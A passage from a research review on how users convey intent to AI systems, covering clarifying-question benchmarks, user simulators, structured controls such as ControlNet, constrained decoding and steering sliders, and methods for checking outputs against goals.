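| Chooses questions with a belief graph | 45.6 | 62.3 | 51.1 |
| Keeps a record of requirements and checks it | 56.9 | 71.6 | 57.5 |
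| Builds up a playbook from earlier tasks | 58.0 | 71.4 | 59.5 |

Clarifying questions raised success by at most 5.5 points in shopping and by nearly 22 in retail service. Zhang, Chao and colleagues think questions help more in the service tasks because misunderstandings there have greater consequences. An agent that misunderstands a customer may alter the wrong order.

In shopping, the belief graph led to worse results than never asking questions. Its questions used up the user's patience but uncovered only 14% of the hidden requirements, compared with 34% for the agent that simply asked when the request seemed unclear.

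When the researchers turned off the goal changes, the advantage of asking questions almost disappeared in shopping, where the silent agent succeeded 61.6% of the time and the agent with the playbook 62.7%. In retail service, simple questions still raised success from 73.4% to 86.9%. Questions therefore helped mainly with changing goals in shopping, but also with fixed goals in retail service. Even agents that asked questions often failed to keep up with changes. In 66% to 74% of the retail service failures after a goal change, the agent's result would have satisfied the user's earlier goal.

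The user's behavior mattered as much as the agent's method. On the same retail service tasks, the agent that simply asked succeeded 77% of the time with "dependent" users, who were more patient and gave two details per answer. With "avoidant" users, who were less patient and refused half the questions, it succeeded only 41% of the time. The researchers chose these settings to put agents under different kinds of pressure, and they also chose the penalties of two and four points. The percentages therefore can't show how often asking would be worthwhile in ordinary use.

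The study also analysed 16,596 real sessions from a commercial agent platform over ten weeks. Two language models judged whether the user's later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request. Of the sessions on which the two models agreed, 23.7% showed misaligned intent. These sessions needed more tool calls, such as web searches and file edits, and got lower quality scores. The figure covers only sessions with at least two user messages, so it isn't a rate for all use of the platform. It also includes cases where users changed their minds, as well as those where agents misunderstood them.

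### Correct answers lost in translation

Even a good answer helps only if the model uses it correctly. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 189 tasks in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical statements. Each task was to turn an English description of a program into a formal specification, made up of a *precondition* (the inputs the program must handle) and a *postcondition* (what the output must satisfy).

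Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the questions. A second copy played the developer and had the correct specification and instructions to answer in plain English. The questioner then used the answers to rewrite the task description, and a model translated the new description into Lean. The baseline was the same model translating the original description. The table shows the percentage of specifications that passed every check.

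| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions | Change with up to 10, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 56.1 | −4.2 (−12.2 to +3.7) |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 | +6.3 (0.0 to +12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8 | 64.6 | 64.6 | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 60.3 | −3.2 (−10.6 to +4.2) |

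None of these changes is conclusive. With GPT-5.6 and up to three questions, 24 tasks went from failing to passing and 12 went from passing to failing. If the questions made no difference, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. The losses with Sonnet 4.6 are even more compatible with chance. Each pair of models also had its own conversations, so the differences between rows may not come from the translators alone.

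The results for Sonnet 4.6 show how correct answers could still have led to worse specifications. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the postcondition has to state that the output is at least as large as every number in the list and that it is in the list. Without the second requirement, 100 would be an acceptable answer for a list of 1, 2 and 3. A translator given a longer description, with rules about empty lists and ties, has more chances to omit that requirement or write invalid Lean.

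Something like this seems to have happened. With up to ten questions, Sonnet 4.6 wrote valid Lean for 145 tasks, down from 162. A postcondition has to rule out wrong outputs without ruling out right ones. The number that passed the first check fell by 19, and the number that passed the second fell by 15. Of the specifications that were valid Lean, the share that passed every check rose slightly, from 70% to 73%, though the two sets of tasks weren't the same.

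Some gains could come partly from how the specifications were checked. A task counted as a failure when the checker couldn't decide whether the specification was correct, so a clearer description might have made the specification easier to check rather than more accurate. The simulated developer was also about as well informed as a user can be, while a real one might not have thought about ties until someone asked.

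### How deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on how often Claude Code, a coding agent, asks questions in ordinary use. Claude Code can edit files and run programs on a user's computer. In Plan Mode, it proposes a plan for the user to approve before it changes anything.

In about 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions increased faster than users' interruptions as tasks became harder. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 11% were to get approval for an action. Users can usually choose between worked-out approaches more easily than they can answer an open question about what they want.

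Of users' interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 5% were to change the requirements. Some of the first group were probably answers to questions the agent should have asked. The 5% includes only changes that users announced by interrupting, not the silent changes in Drift-Bench++.

Experienced Claude Code users relied less on approving actions in advance. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Letting the agent run and interrupting when needed is sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, as they usually are in code. In a separate sample of agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

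Claude itself sorted these sessions into categories, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments. Plan Mode may also have affected the counts. The data show when the agent asked questions, but not whether asking improved the work.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Developers can also influence an agent through its system prompt, the standing instructions that come with it. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026) compares the system prompts of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The wording of both seems to have moved towards more independence for the agent.

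### Simulated users who answer too well

Research on clarifying questions depends heavily on simulated users, who tend to be easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of customer across 165 retail and airline tasks. The models were more cooperative, tended to give all their information at the start, and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting, as a person might have. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

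A score out of 100 combined six measures of resemblance to people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. They also gave generous ratings, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were higher than people's by 18% of the scale.

This could bias a test of clarifying questions in either direction. A simulator that gives every detail in its first message makes questions look unnecessary, while one that answers every question clearly makes them look more useful than they are. The people in the study followed written instructions, so they could look up what their customer wanted. People with half-formed goals of their own would probably differ from the simulators even more.

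The choice of simulator also affects what an assistant learns. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small model with different simulators and tested the trained assistants with 283 people. When the simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (plus or minus 4.2 points), so the training made no detectable difference. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages to chatbots, the figure was 58.1% (plus or minus 3.8).

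In automated tests, using a larger model to role-play the user did not make it a better training partner, but using a larger simulator trained on real messages did. The simulator's advantage over the role-playing model was greatest for open-ended work such as creative writing. The two did not differ significantly in maths and coding, perhaps because success there depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

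The two studies partly conflict. UserLM-8B, a simulator trained in much the same way as the successful one, scored only 62.0 for resemblance in the test by Zhou and colleagues, well below the best general-purpose models. It is a small model trained on chatbot conversations, whereas the test required it to play a customer with a detailed brief. A simulator may need examples of the kind of conversation it is meant to imitate.

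Role-playing simulators sometimes work as training partners, too. Wu and colleagues used one to train their writing assistant, and Pranav M R and colleagues used one to train their assistant that asks about pictures. Both assistants did better with real people than their untrained versions did. No one has yet made that comparison for the questioning methods in Drift-Bench++ or for the Lean specifications.

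## Controls other than free text

Users answer most clarifying questions in words, which is easy when the answer is a date or a name. But suppose the jazz client pictures the trumpeter leaning back at a certain angle, with the trumpet's bell just touching the rim of a water tower. A paragraph might not get that across, but a rough sketch would show it in ten seconds. Sketches, masks, sliders, reference images and schemas are forms of structured control.

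### What is cheaper to show than to say

A picture 1,024 pixels square contains about a million points, so clicking on one of them can convey 20 bits of information. A click that is accurate only to a patch ten pixels wide still conveys about 13. The phrase "near the top left" conveys about three, because it narrows the position to perhaps a ninth of the picture. A drawn line specifies many points at once, along with the angles between them. Users could type coordinates instead, but few people picture a scene that way.

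Words also seem to work less well for describing layout when a picture has several parts. In *Enhancing AI Image-Generation*, Xie and Chen had 11 people edit machine-written captions so that an image generator would copy 12 artworks. Another 57 people judged the results, and the edited captions gave the closer match for nine of the 12. After editing, raters cited structure more often as a reason for their votes on all three pictures of a single figure, but editing helped less with scenery, objects and groups.

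Some details are easier to describe in words than to set with other controls. Typing "all the red circles" is quicker than clicking on each one, and the single word "1920s" specifies the style of the lettering, border and palette.

### What each control fixes

| What it fixes | Typical input | On the jazz poster |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Sketch, pose, depth map | Where the band stands and how the trumpeter leans |
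| Region | Mask | The border may change and the rest may not |
| Likeness or style | Reference image | The look of last year's poster |
| Degree | Slider | How crowded the rooftop is |
| Form | Template, schema | A festival listing with a date, a venue and a price |

A pose is drawn as a stick figure, and a depth map is a picture in which brightness stands for distance. Either one specifies where things go but not what they look like, so the client still needs a prompt for the colours and the mood. A mask gives the firmest guarantee of the picture controls, because the software can copy everything outside it from the old picture. A reference image is the loosest, because the model has to infer which of its many properties the client liked.

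### How an image model reads a sketch

*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets an existing image generator follow a spatial map such as a sketch, a pose or a depth map. The method is old for this field but still in use. For example, *Text2Thermal* (2026) uses it to make thermal images.

The original version worked with Stable Diffusion, whose network has 25 blocks. Twelve of them condense the noisy picture into a compact description, one sits in the middle, and twelve build the picture back up. Zhang and colleagues locked all 25 so that further training couldn't damage them. They then copied the first 13 and trained the copy.

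During generation, a small extra network shrinks the sketch to the size of the grid on which the model works. The copy receives the shrunken sketch along with the noisy picture and the prompt. Its outputs then go into the second half of the original network, which adds them to its own signals. For a single block, the calculation is

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂( F(x + Z₁(c); Θ′) ),

where x is the incoming signal, c is the sketch, Θ stands for the locked settings and Θ′ for the copy's. Z₁ and Z₂ are simple layers that multiply their input by adjustable weights.

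Those weights all start at zero, so the second term is initially zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Random starting values would make the new branch feed noise into a working model. When Zhang and colleagues tried them, the results dropped to about the level of a much cruder version with no real copy.

Training uses ordinary pictures paired with their maps, which software can extract automatically. The researchers blanked out half the prompts so that the copy would learn to get meaning from the map alone. The model at first produced good pictures that ignored the map, then abruptly began to follow it, usually within 10,000 training steps.

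ControlNet largely avoided a trade-off between fidelity to a sketch and image quality that users of an earlier method had to make. Twelve people ranked pictures that five methods had made from 20 hand-drawn sketches, with 5 as the best rank. ControlNet averaged 4.28 for fidelity and 4.22 for quality. Turning up the earlier method's setting for how closely to follow the sketch raised its fidelity from 2.31 to 3.28 but lowered its quality from 3.21 to 2.52.

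ControlNet doesn't follow a map exactly, though. In another test, it made pictures from maps that labelled each region as sky, wall and so on, and software then labelled the regions in those pictures. The overlap between the software's labels and the original maps was 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. The software scored only 0.58 on the real photographs, so some of the shortfall came from its own errors.

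### How a schema limits the next token

A program that reads a model's text output may need a date in one field and a whole number in another. A *schema* formally describes these requirements. A developer can put the schema in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. Alternatively, the developer can use *constrained decoding*, which blocks every next token that would violate the schema.

Suppose a model is filling in a calendar entry for a half-hour meeting. The schema requires a whole number in a field called duration_minutes, and the model has just written the field's name and a colon. The probabilities in this example are invented.

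| Possible next token | Model's probability | Fits the schema? | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opening quotation mark, as in "half an hour" | 50% | No | 0% |
| 30 | 30% | Yes | 75% |
| 180 | 10% | Yes | 25% |
| about | 10% | No | 0% |

As *XGrammar* (2024) explains, the software sets the scores of the invalid tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities, so 30 is still three times as likely as 180. The software repeats this for every token until the entry is complete.

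Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual shortcut: turning the schema into a chart of every state the text can be in. The software works out the allowed tokens for each state in advance, then looks them up as it generates text. According to *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), some newer engines instead track the grammar as the text grows.

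*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures how much freedom a schema leaves by adding up log₂ of the number of allowed tokens at each step. A fixed string such as a field name adds nothing. A field that can only be Friday or Saturday adds one bit if each day is a single token. Neither this count nor the blocking of disallowed tokens depends on which day the user wanted. Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a completed output but not its meaning, so a three-hour entry for a half-hour meeting can still pass.

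*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Between 79% and 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema without constrained decoding, and all of them did with it. Some content errors disappeared too. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and forcing them to write numbers made every value correct.

The models still made errors of understanding. One task required a web search and then an email. The smallest model only ever did the search, which the schema accepted because it required at least one action. Another model did both, but the body of its email was an empty numbered list, "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

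Enforcing a format in the decoder can make answers worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a small model 200 requests for calendar entries. Every entry fitted the schema, both when only the prompt described it and when the decoder enforced it, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. In one entry, for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the date, time, attendee and topic were right but the duration was 180 minutes.

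Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 had only the duration wrong, which looks more like one model's trouble with one field than a general loss of ability. In a broader test with three small models and short puzzles, enforcing a schema cut correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%, though one of the three models improved. When Ray counted only correct answers that a program could use, the drop was smaller, from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers produced without enforcement were in an unusable format.

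The models in both studies had at most about four billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's large models, which have more spare capacity. Ray advises letting the model work out its answer freely and then putting it into the required form. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) similarly proposes an unconstrained draft before the constrained output.

### Pointing and dragging

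Users can also point at part of an output and say what to do with it. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface for this built on GPT-3.5. In a story, for example, a user can select the words "a White Rabbit" and type "add description of its tail". The model receives the whole passage but rewrites only the selected words, and the interface pastes them back in, so the rest of the story can't change.

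Users can also drag things into the prompt. To add a stem to a drawing of a flower, they type "draw a black line from here to there", then drop a petal on the word "here" and a point in the drawing on "there". Each finished prompt becomes a button they can reuse on something else.

Twelve people used DirectGPT and a replica of ChatGPT to edit prose, program code and simple drawings, for a total of 288 tasks. Both interfaces used the same model, and each task had a three-minute limit.

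| Average per task | Replica of ChatGPT | DirectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 min 57 s | 56 s |
| Prompts | 3.67 | 1.90 |
| Words per prompt | 20.0 | 5.8 |
| Closeness to the target, out of 5 | 3.89 | 4.84 |
| Tasks that ran out of time | 35% | 8% |

Participants rated how closely the results matched what they intended. DirectGPT's advantage was 1.58 points for prose and 1.17 for drawings, but only 0.10 for code, a difference that was not significant. Code already has names and an obvious order, so a person can identify the part to change with a phrase like "the first inner for loop". Prose offers few such ways to identify a part, and one participant found it "horrible" to describe places in a long text by paragraph, sentence and occurrence.

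The tasks suited DirectGPT, since three in four involved changing particular parts of something. For the fourth kind, such as putting a whole passage into the future tense, everyone just typed a prompt. The old model also exaggerated DirectGPT's advantage over the chat interface. When people using chat asked for the nose to be removed from a smiley face, the model often removed the eyes too. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a user typing a prompt would still have to say which of five identical petals they meant.

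### Sliders that the system finds

Pointing works only if the user knows what to change. A writer may feel that a draft is wrong without being able to say how. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tries to help by giving writers sliders for properties they haven't named.

DimSteer finds these properties by looking at how the model's own drafts vary. It has the model answer the user's prompt 30 times and records the model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it writes. It averages these over each draft, so each draft becomes one long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Principal component analysis, a standard method, then finds the direction in which the 30 points are most spread out, followed by the directions with the second and third most spread.

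At this stage a direction is only a list of numbers. To name it, DimSteer takes drafts from the direction's two ends and has a second language model describe the main difference between them in a word or two and identify which end has more of it. For an urgent message about a system crash, the resulting sliders were Urgency, Formality and Directness. DimSteer drops a slider if its name is too similar to another's.

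When the writer moves a slider, DimSteer has the model write the draft again and changes its activations at every token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃).

Here h is the activations at one layer, ‖h‖ is their overall size, each v is a direction, and each α is a slider's setting, from −1.5 to 1.5. The prompt stays the same. Writers can also name a property of their own, and the system finds a direction for it by comparing text that has the property with text that lacks it.

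Sixteen people who were used to writing with AI revised five drafts with the sliders and revised the same five by chatting with the same model. In the slider condition, the researchers told them to rely on the sliders and not to type instructions.

| | Chat | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, out of 7 (median) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort, out of 7 (median) | 6 | 2 |
| Success, out of 7 (median) | 6 | 6 |
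| Average time per draft | 5.72 min | 3.22 min |
| Felt more in control with it | 7 people | 9 people |
| Would rather use it for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

The sliders made the work much easier, but people didn't think the results were any better, and half would still choose chat for their own writing. Those who preferred chat liked being able to explain exactly what they wanted. Several people asked for both, which the full version of DimSteer allows.

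All 16 participants said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for them. One participant, who wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable, found a slider called Dissonance and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it." This is good evidence that sliders help people who lack the words for what they want. It is less clear whether the other participants already had these preferences or formed them when they saw the labels.

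The study also can't show that DimSteer's way of finding properties is what helped, because the chat condition had no sliders. In a small follow-up, eight people compared DimSteer's labels with ones that GPT-5.6 Luna suggested for the same prompts. They found about the same share useful (81% of DimSteer's and 84% of Luna's), but they called 29% of DimSteer's labels both useful and unexpected, compared with 17% of Luna's.

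*PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets users define a direction of change by choosing example images instead of describing it in words. To make a portrait look older, the user picks some older faces and some younger ones from a map of generated pictures. The system averages the internal representations of each group, subtracts the younger average from the older one, and adds the difference to the portrait. The user sets how much of it to add with a slider.

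### What goes wrong

The control a user needs may not exist, because a ControlNet must be trained separately for each kind of input map (*OmniControlNet*, 2024). One trained on sketches, for example, can't use a depth map. Each ControlNet is also large, nearly half the size of the main network according to *Simplifying Control Mechanism in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025).

DimSteer has a subtler version of this problem. In an earlier test of its method, people looked at drafts and listed the style changes they would want, and the two main directions for each prompt covered only about 44% of them. Because DimSteer looks for differences between drafts, it can't offer a slider for anything all 30 drafts share. A writer who is tired of a habit the model shows in every draft will have to identify it without the tool's help.

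A control can also change several properties at once. Participants in the DimSteer study mostly agreed that the labels described what the sliders did, but were close to neutral on whether the sliders did *only* that (median 4.5 out of 7). Thirteen of them used a view that marked every changed word, presumably to check for other changes.

In PolyGandr, for example, pushing a woman's portrait far in the older direction turned it into a man's. Suppose the older examples were 80% men and the younger ones 40%. Subtracting one average from the other would leave differences in both age and sex, and the slider would add both. If the younger examples were also 80% men, the difference in sex would disappear. The researchers fixed the portrait similarly, by changing the mix of younger faces. Users can do this only after they notice the fault, and they might miss it if the property is less obvious than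 sex.

Two controls may contradict each other. If the user's sketch has three musicians and the prompt specifies four, ControlNet still produces a picture, without warning the user that it didn't follow one of the instructions. When a user supplies two maps, such as a pose map and a depth map, ControlNet adds their signals together. HRFD, the system by Wang and colleagues that learns from the pictures a user likes, sometimes picks features that don't go together. A language model then tries to reconcile them in the next prompt, and the user sees only the resulting pictures.

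PolyGandr does better when it's used to design metal structures that fold up from a flat sheet, where a solver checks every shape and reports any that can't be built. But it didn't show which change would help, so the engineer who tried it had to find one mostly by trial and error.

Finally, some controls require skill. The model copies a badly drawn arm from a sketch as closely as a good one. The client could avoid drawing by photographing a friend with a trumpet and letting software extract the pose. Technical settings are harder to avoid. Of the 11 people who made pictures for Xie and Chen, 10 already knew ComfyUI, a program in which users connect ControlNet and other add-ons themselves and set the strength of each. A beginner would have the same trouble with those strength settings as people have with seeds.

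These controls take extra effort, but they give users precision and often make results repeatable. The client can reuse the trumpeter's pose with ten different prompts, or with another model built on the same version of Stable Diffusion, since a ControlNet works there without new training. A schema gives a thousand festival listings the same fields. DimSteer's sliders are less reusable because it finds them again for each prompt, so the Formality slider may not have exactly the same effect on the next message.

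### What products offer

The design newsletter elizlaraki notes that Midjourney and Freepik let users pick an image's proportions from a list. People who know the code for setting proportions can still type it into the prompt, but the list lets everyone else see the options. The newsletter describes other products in which people sketch, select or drag things directly. People who run open models in ComfyUI can combine sketches, poses, depth maps and reference images.

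For text, the newsletter puts ChatGPT and Claude at the other end of the range, as pure chat interfaces that are open-ended but hard to steer. Developers have more control than ordinary users. Since 2024, OpenAI has let them enforce a schema on the output, and free tools such as Outlines and XGrammar do the same for open models. Sliders like DimSteer's require access to a model's activations, so outsiders can add them to an open model but not to one they can reach only through a company's website.

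## Checking an output against the goal

All four remedies depend on the user noticing that an output differs from what they wanted. Someone choosing among posters has to see which one is closest to what they had in mind, and users move a slider only when something looks wrong. A model can ask a clarifying question before it produces any output, but the user still has to check that it acted on the answer.

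Some mismatches are much easier to notice than others. If the jazz client asked for a red piano and got a blue one, they would see the mistake at a glance. A fault in a program appears only when somebody tries an input that triggers it. Suppose a program compares two scores from 1 to 100 and mishandles ties. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs are ties, so a user who tries five pairs at random has about a 5% chance of seeing the fault. Readers of a long report will miss an omission unless they already know what the report should have covered. Even if an answer passes a check, the same prompt may produce a faulty one the next day because language models' output is probabilistic, as Subramonyam and colleagues note.

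### Criteria that change during grading

Users also need a standard to check against, and they often work it out while checking. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool for developers who check many outputs from one prompt. In EvalGen, a language model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and then writes several checks for each one. Some checks are short Python programs and others are instructions for a language model acting as grader. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

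On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad ones, compared with 49% for an earlier method that used no human input on the criteria. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good descriptions.

Nine practitioners then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. Their prompt told a model to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of the five began by failing any list with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to require only that most entries were. Another participant, unsure what to do about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

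Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*: people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them decide on the criteria. They doubt that participants would have reached stable criteria with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs could prompt new changes. One short session with nine people can't establish that. It is also unclear whether every change was an improvement. Someone who relaxes "all" to "most" may have realised that the strict rule was pointless, or may just be settling for what the model can do.

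Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found similar changes among ten experts in nutrition or maths teaching and ten ordinary users. Participants wrote criteria for a model's answers before seeing any, then revised them after reading three. One dietitian excluded the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an answer had recommended them. Experts who had set no requirements for visual formatting began to ask for it after seeing neatly formatted answers. The outputs exposed real gaps in the criteria but also gave people new ideas about what an answer should look like.

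People can also apply the same criteria differently on different days. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 means perfect consistency. On a ten-point scale, one person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded random variation. Yet the weight the raters gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable. Zhang, Wang and Chen also used the first ratings to tune a system that selected new ideas, but the apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea.

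A specification written in advance is therefore best treated as a draft. A user can write one, grade a handful of varied outputs, revise the criteria and then regrade the first outputs, because their grades may reflect the old criteria. (One EvalGen participant instead gave bad grades just to be consistent with earlier ones.) Requirements that don't depend on the user's taste, such as a legal notice or a maximum file size, can usually stay fixed. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, argues for deriving the criteria from the outputs, by finding what outputs with the same score have in common and what separates them from the rest.

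### Splitting a request into questions

Once the criteria are set, software can do some of the checking. A common method for images is to turn the prompt into small questions and have a vision model answer them about the image.

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the method with the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean." GPT-3 listed the elements of the prompt, such as "wet", "dog" and "beach", and wrote two questions about each, such as "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?" A second language model answered the questions from the prompt alone, and the software dropped any question where the two models disagreed. A vision model then answered the remaining questions from the image. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

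To test TIFA's scores, people rated how well 800 pictures matched their prompts. The rank correlation between their ratings and the scores was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. CLIPScore, which compares the whole picture with the whole prompt, had a correlation of 0.33. The best vision model gave the same answer as people to 84.5% of the questions. When it marked a picture wrong, the model itself was mistaken in just under a quarter of cases.

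Early checkers of this kind could also contradict themselves, reporting that there was no motorcycle in a picture and that the motorcycle was blue. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) fixed this by having a language model break the prompt into single facts, write a yes-or-no question for each, and record which questions depend on others. If the answer to "Is there a motorcycle?" is no, the software skips the question about its colour. Experts who reviewed the questions for 30 prompts found that 96.5% asked about just one fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's.

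Cho and colleagues wanted the questions to cover everything in the prompt and nothing else. That rule makes sense for testing whether a generator follows prompts, but it leaves unstated details unchecked. The questions for the illustrator's cat would cover the pipe and the newspaper but not the breed. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) keeps this rule by instructing its checker to ask only about facts stated in the prompt. *DEPICT* (2026) loosens it slightly. Its model answers each question once from the picture and once from the prompt, and when answering from the prompt, it may consider what a correct picture should show beyond the literal words. This could catch a missing detail that any reader would expect, but it still wouldn't reveal that the illustrator wanted a Persian.

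On at least some tests, current checkers agree with people much more closely than TIFA did. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.87 on 500 pairs of prompts and pictures, with weaker agreement on lettering and fine layout. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), a model and human judges agreed 98% of the time on whether a picture showed the right subject and 94.5% of the time on the other requirements. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a model gave each picture one overall score for following the prompt, and the correlation with people's scores was only 0.71. These tests used different pictures and measures, so they don't show which method is best.

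A checker that was 94.5% accurate on each of the jazz poster's twelve details would still get at least one detail wrong on about half of all posters, if its errors were independent. The people and the model worked from the same checklist, so the 0.87 shows that they answered its questions similarly, but not that it contained the questions a particular client would have asked.

### Similarity scores as feedback

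A simpler aid shows users a score for how close their picture is to a target. Trinh and colleagues compared four such measures with participants' rankings of their own pictures. Perceptual Similarity, which compares visual features picked up by a neural network, agreed best with the rankings at 0.69, followed by two versions of CLIP at 0.62 and 0.53. ImageHash, which reduces each picture to a short code, reached only 0.25.

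Three of the four measures were therefore moderately accurate, even though seeing a score made no clear difference to participants' results. One likely reason is that a single score doesn't show users what to fix. A user who sees the score drop from 0.70 to 0.65 can't tell whether the new prompt spoiled the lighting or the pose, whereas a list of failed questions would show which. Users also need a target picture to get such a score.

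### Restating what the system did

Another way to expose a misunderstanding is to describe the result in terms the user can check. Michael Xieyang Liu and colleagues tried this in 2023 with people who analyse data in spreadsheets but don't normally write code.

The user types a request, and Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, turns it into a Python program. The system runs the program, shows the result and translates the code back into plain English, in a consistent style that the user can learn to imitate. The user can then correct the description and run it again. Liu and colleagues call this *grounded abstraction matching*. It is "grounded" because the description comes from the code, whereas a paraphrase of the request could repeat the user's words even if the code did something else.

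Suppose a shop owner asks for average sales, and the three rows contain 100, 200 and a blank. The answer is 150 if the program ignores the blank and 100 if it counts the blank as zero. Both numbers look plausible, but a description of the program that includes "treat empty cells as zero" would let the owner spot the problem without reading any Python.

In a study with 24 people, Liu and colleagues compared this approach with general guidance on how to phrase requests. People who saw the descriptions better understood what the model could do and what kind of language it needed. This is good evidence that restating helps people communicate with the system, but it doesn't show how many errors they would catch. The description also has to mention the right things. One that just said "calculate the average of Sales" wouldn't help the owner.

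### Examples and tests

People who can't judge a program may still be able to judge what it should do in a particular case. TiCoder, a system by Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues, relies on this. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests that each pair an input with an expected output. The system shows the user a test that some candidates pass and others fail, and asks whether the expected output is right. It then discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

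For the grocery bill that a student programmer had trouble with, such a test could have the user choose between totals of 15.44 and 15.4401. Most people would know the answer immediately, even if they would never have thought to mention rounding. If each answer eliminated half the candidate programs, three answers would reduce eight to one.

Fakhoury and colleagues reported in 2024 that 15 programmers judged generated code more accurately with this method and found the work less demanding. In a separate test with an idealised simulated user, the share of tasks on which the system's first choice of program was correct rose by an average of 46 percentage points within five answers. Real users would probably gain less because they would make some mistakes. The method also depends on the candidates behaving differently, so it would not draw attention to a problem with ties if all eight programs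 mishandled them in the same way.

### Accepting an output without checking it

These aids are no use to people who accept the output without checking it. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. When the model explained its answer, people relied on it more, whether the answer was right or wrong. An explanation alone can therefore make an error harder to catch. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources, which they could check, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

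Participants in the EvalGen study were similarly deferential. They usually kept the type of check the tool suggested, even in the rare cases where it was a poor choice, such as having a language model count words when a line of code would be more reliable.

Relying on generated code may also leave people less able to find its faults. In early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterward, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest difference on questions about debugging. The quiz didn't measure how many errors developers missed in real work, but debugging is a large part of checking code. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who just had it write the code.

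### When checking costs more than doing the task

Skipping the check can be a reasonable choice, because a thorough one may take longer than doing the work by hand. Let D be the time the task would take without a model, W the time spent prompting and waiting, V the time spent checking, p the chance of a fault and F the time needed to fix it. If the check catches every fault, using the model saves time only when

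W + V + pF < D.

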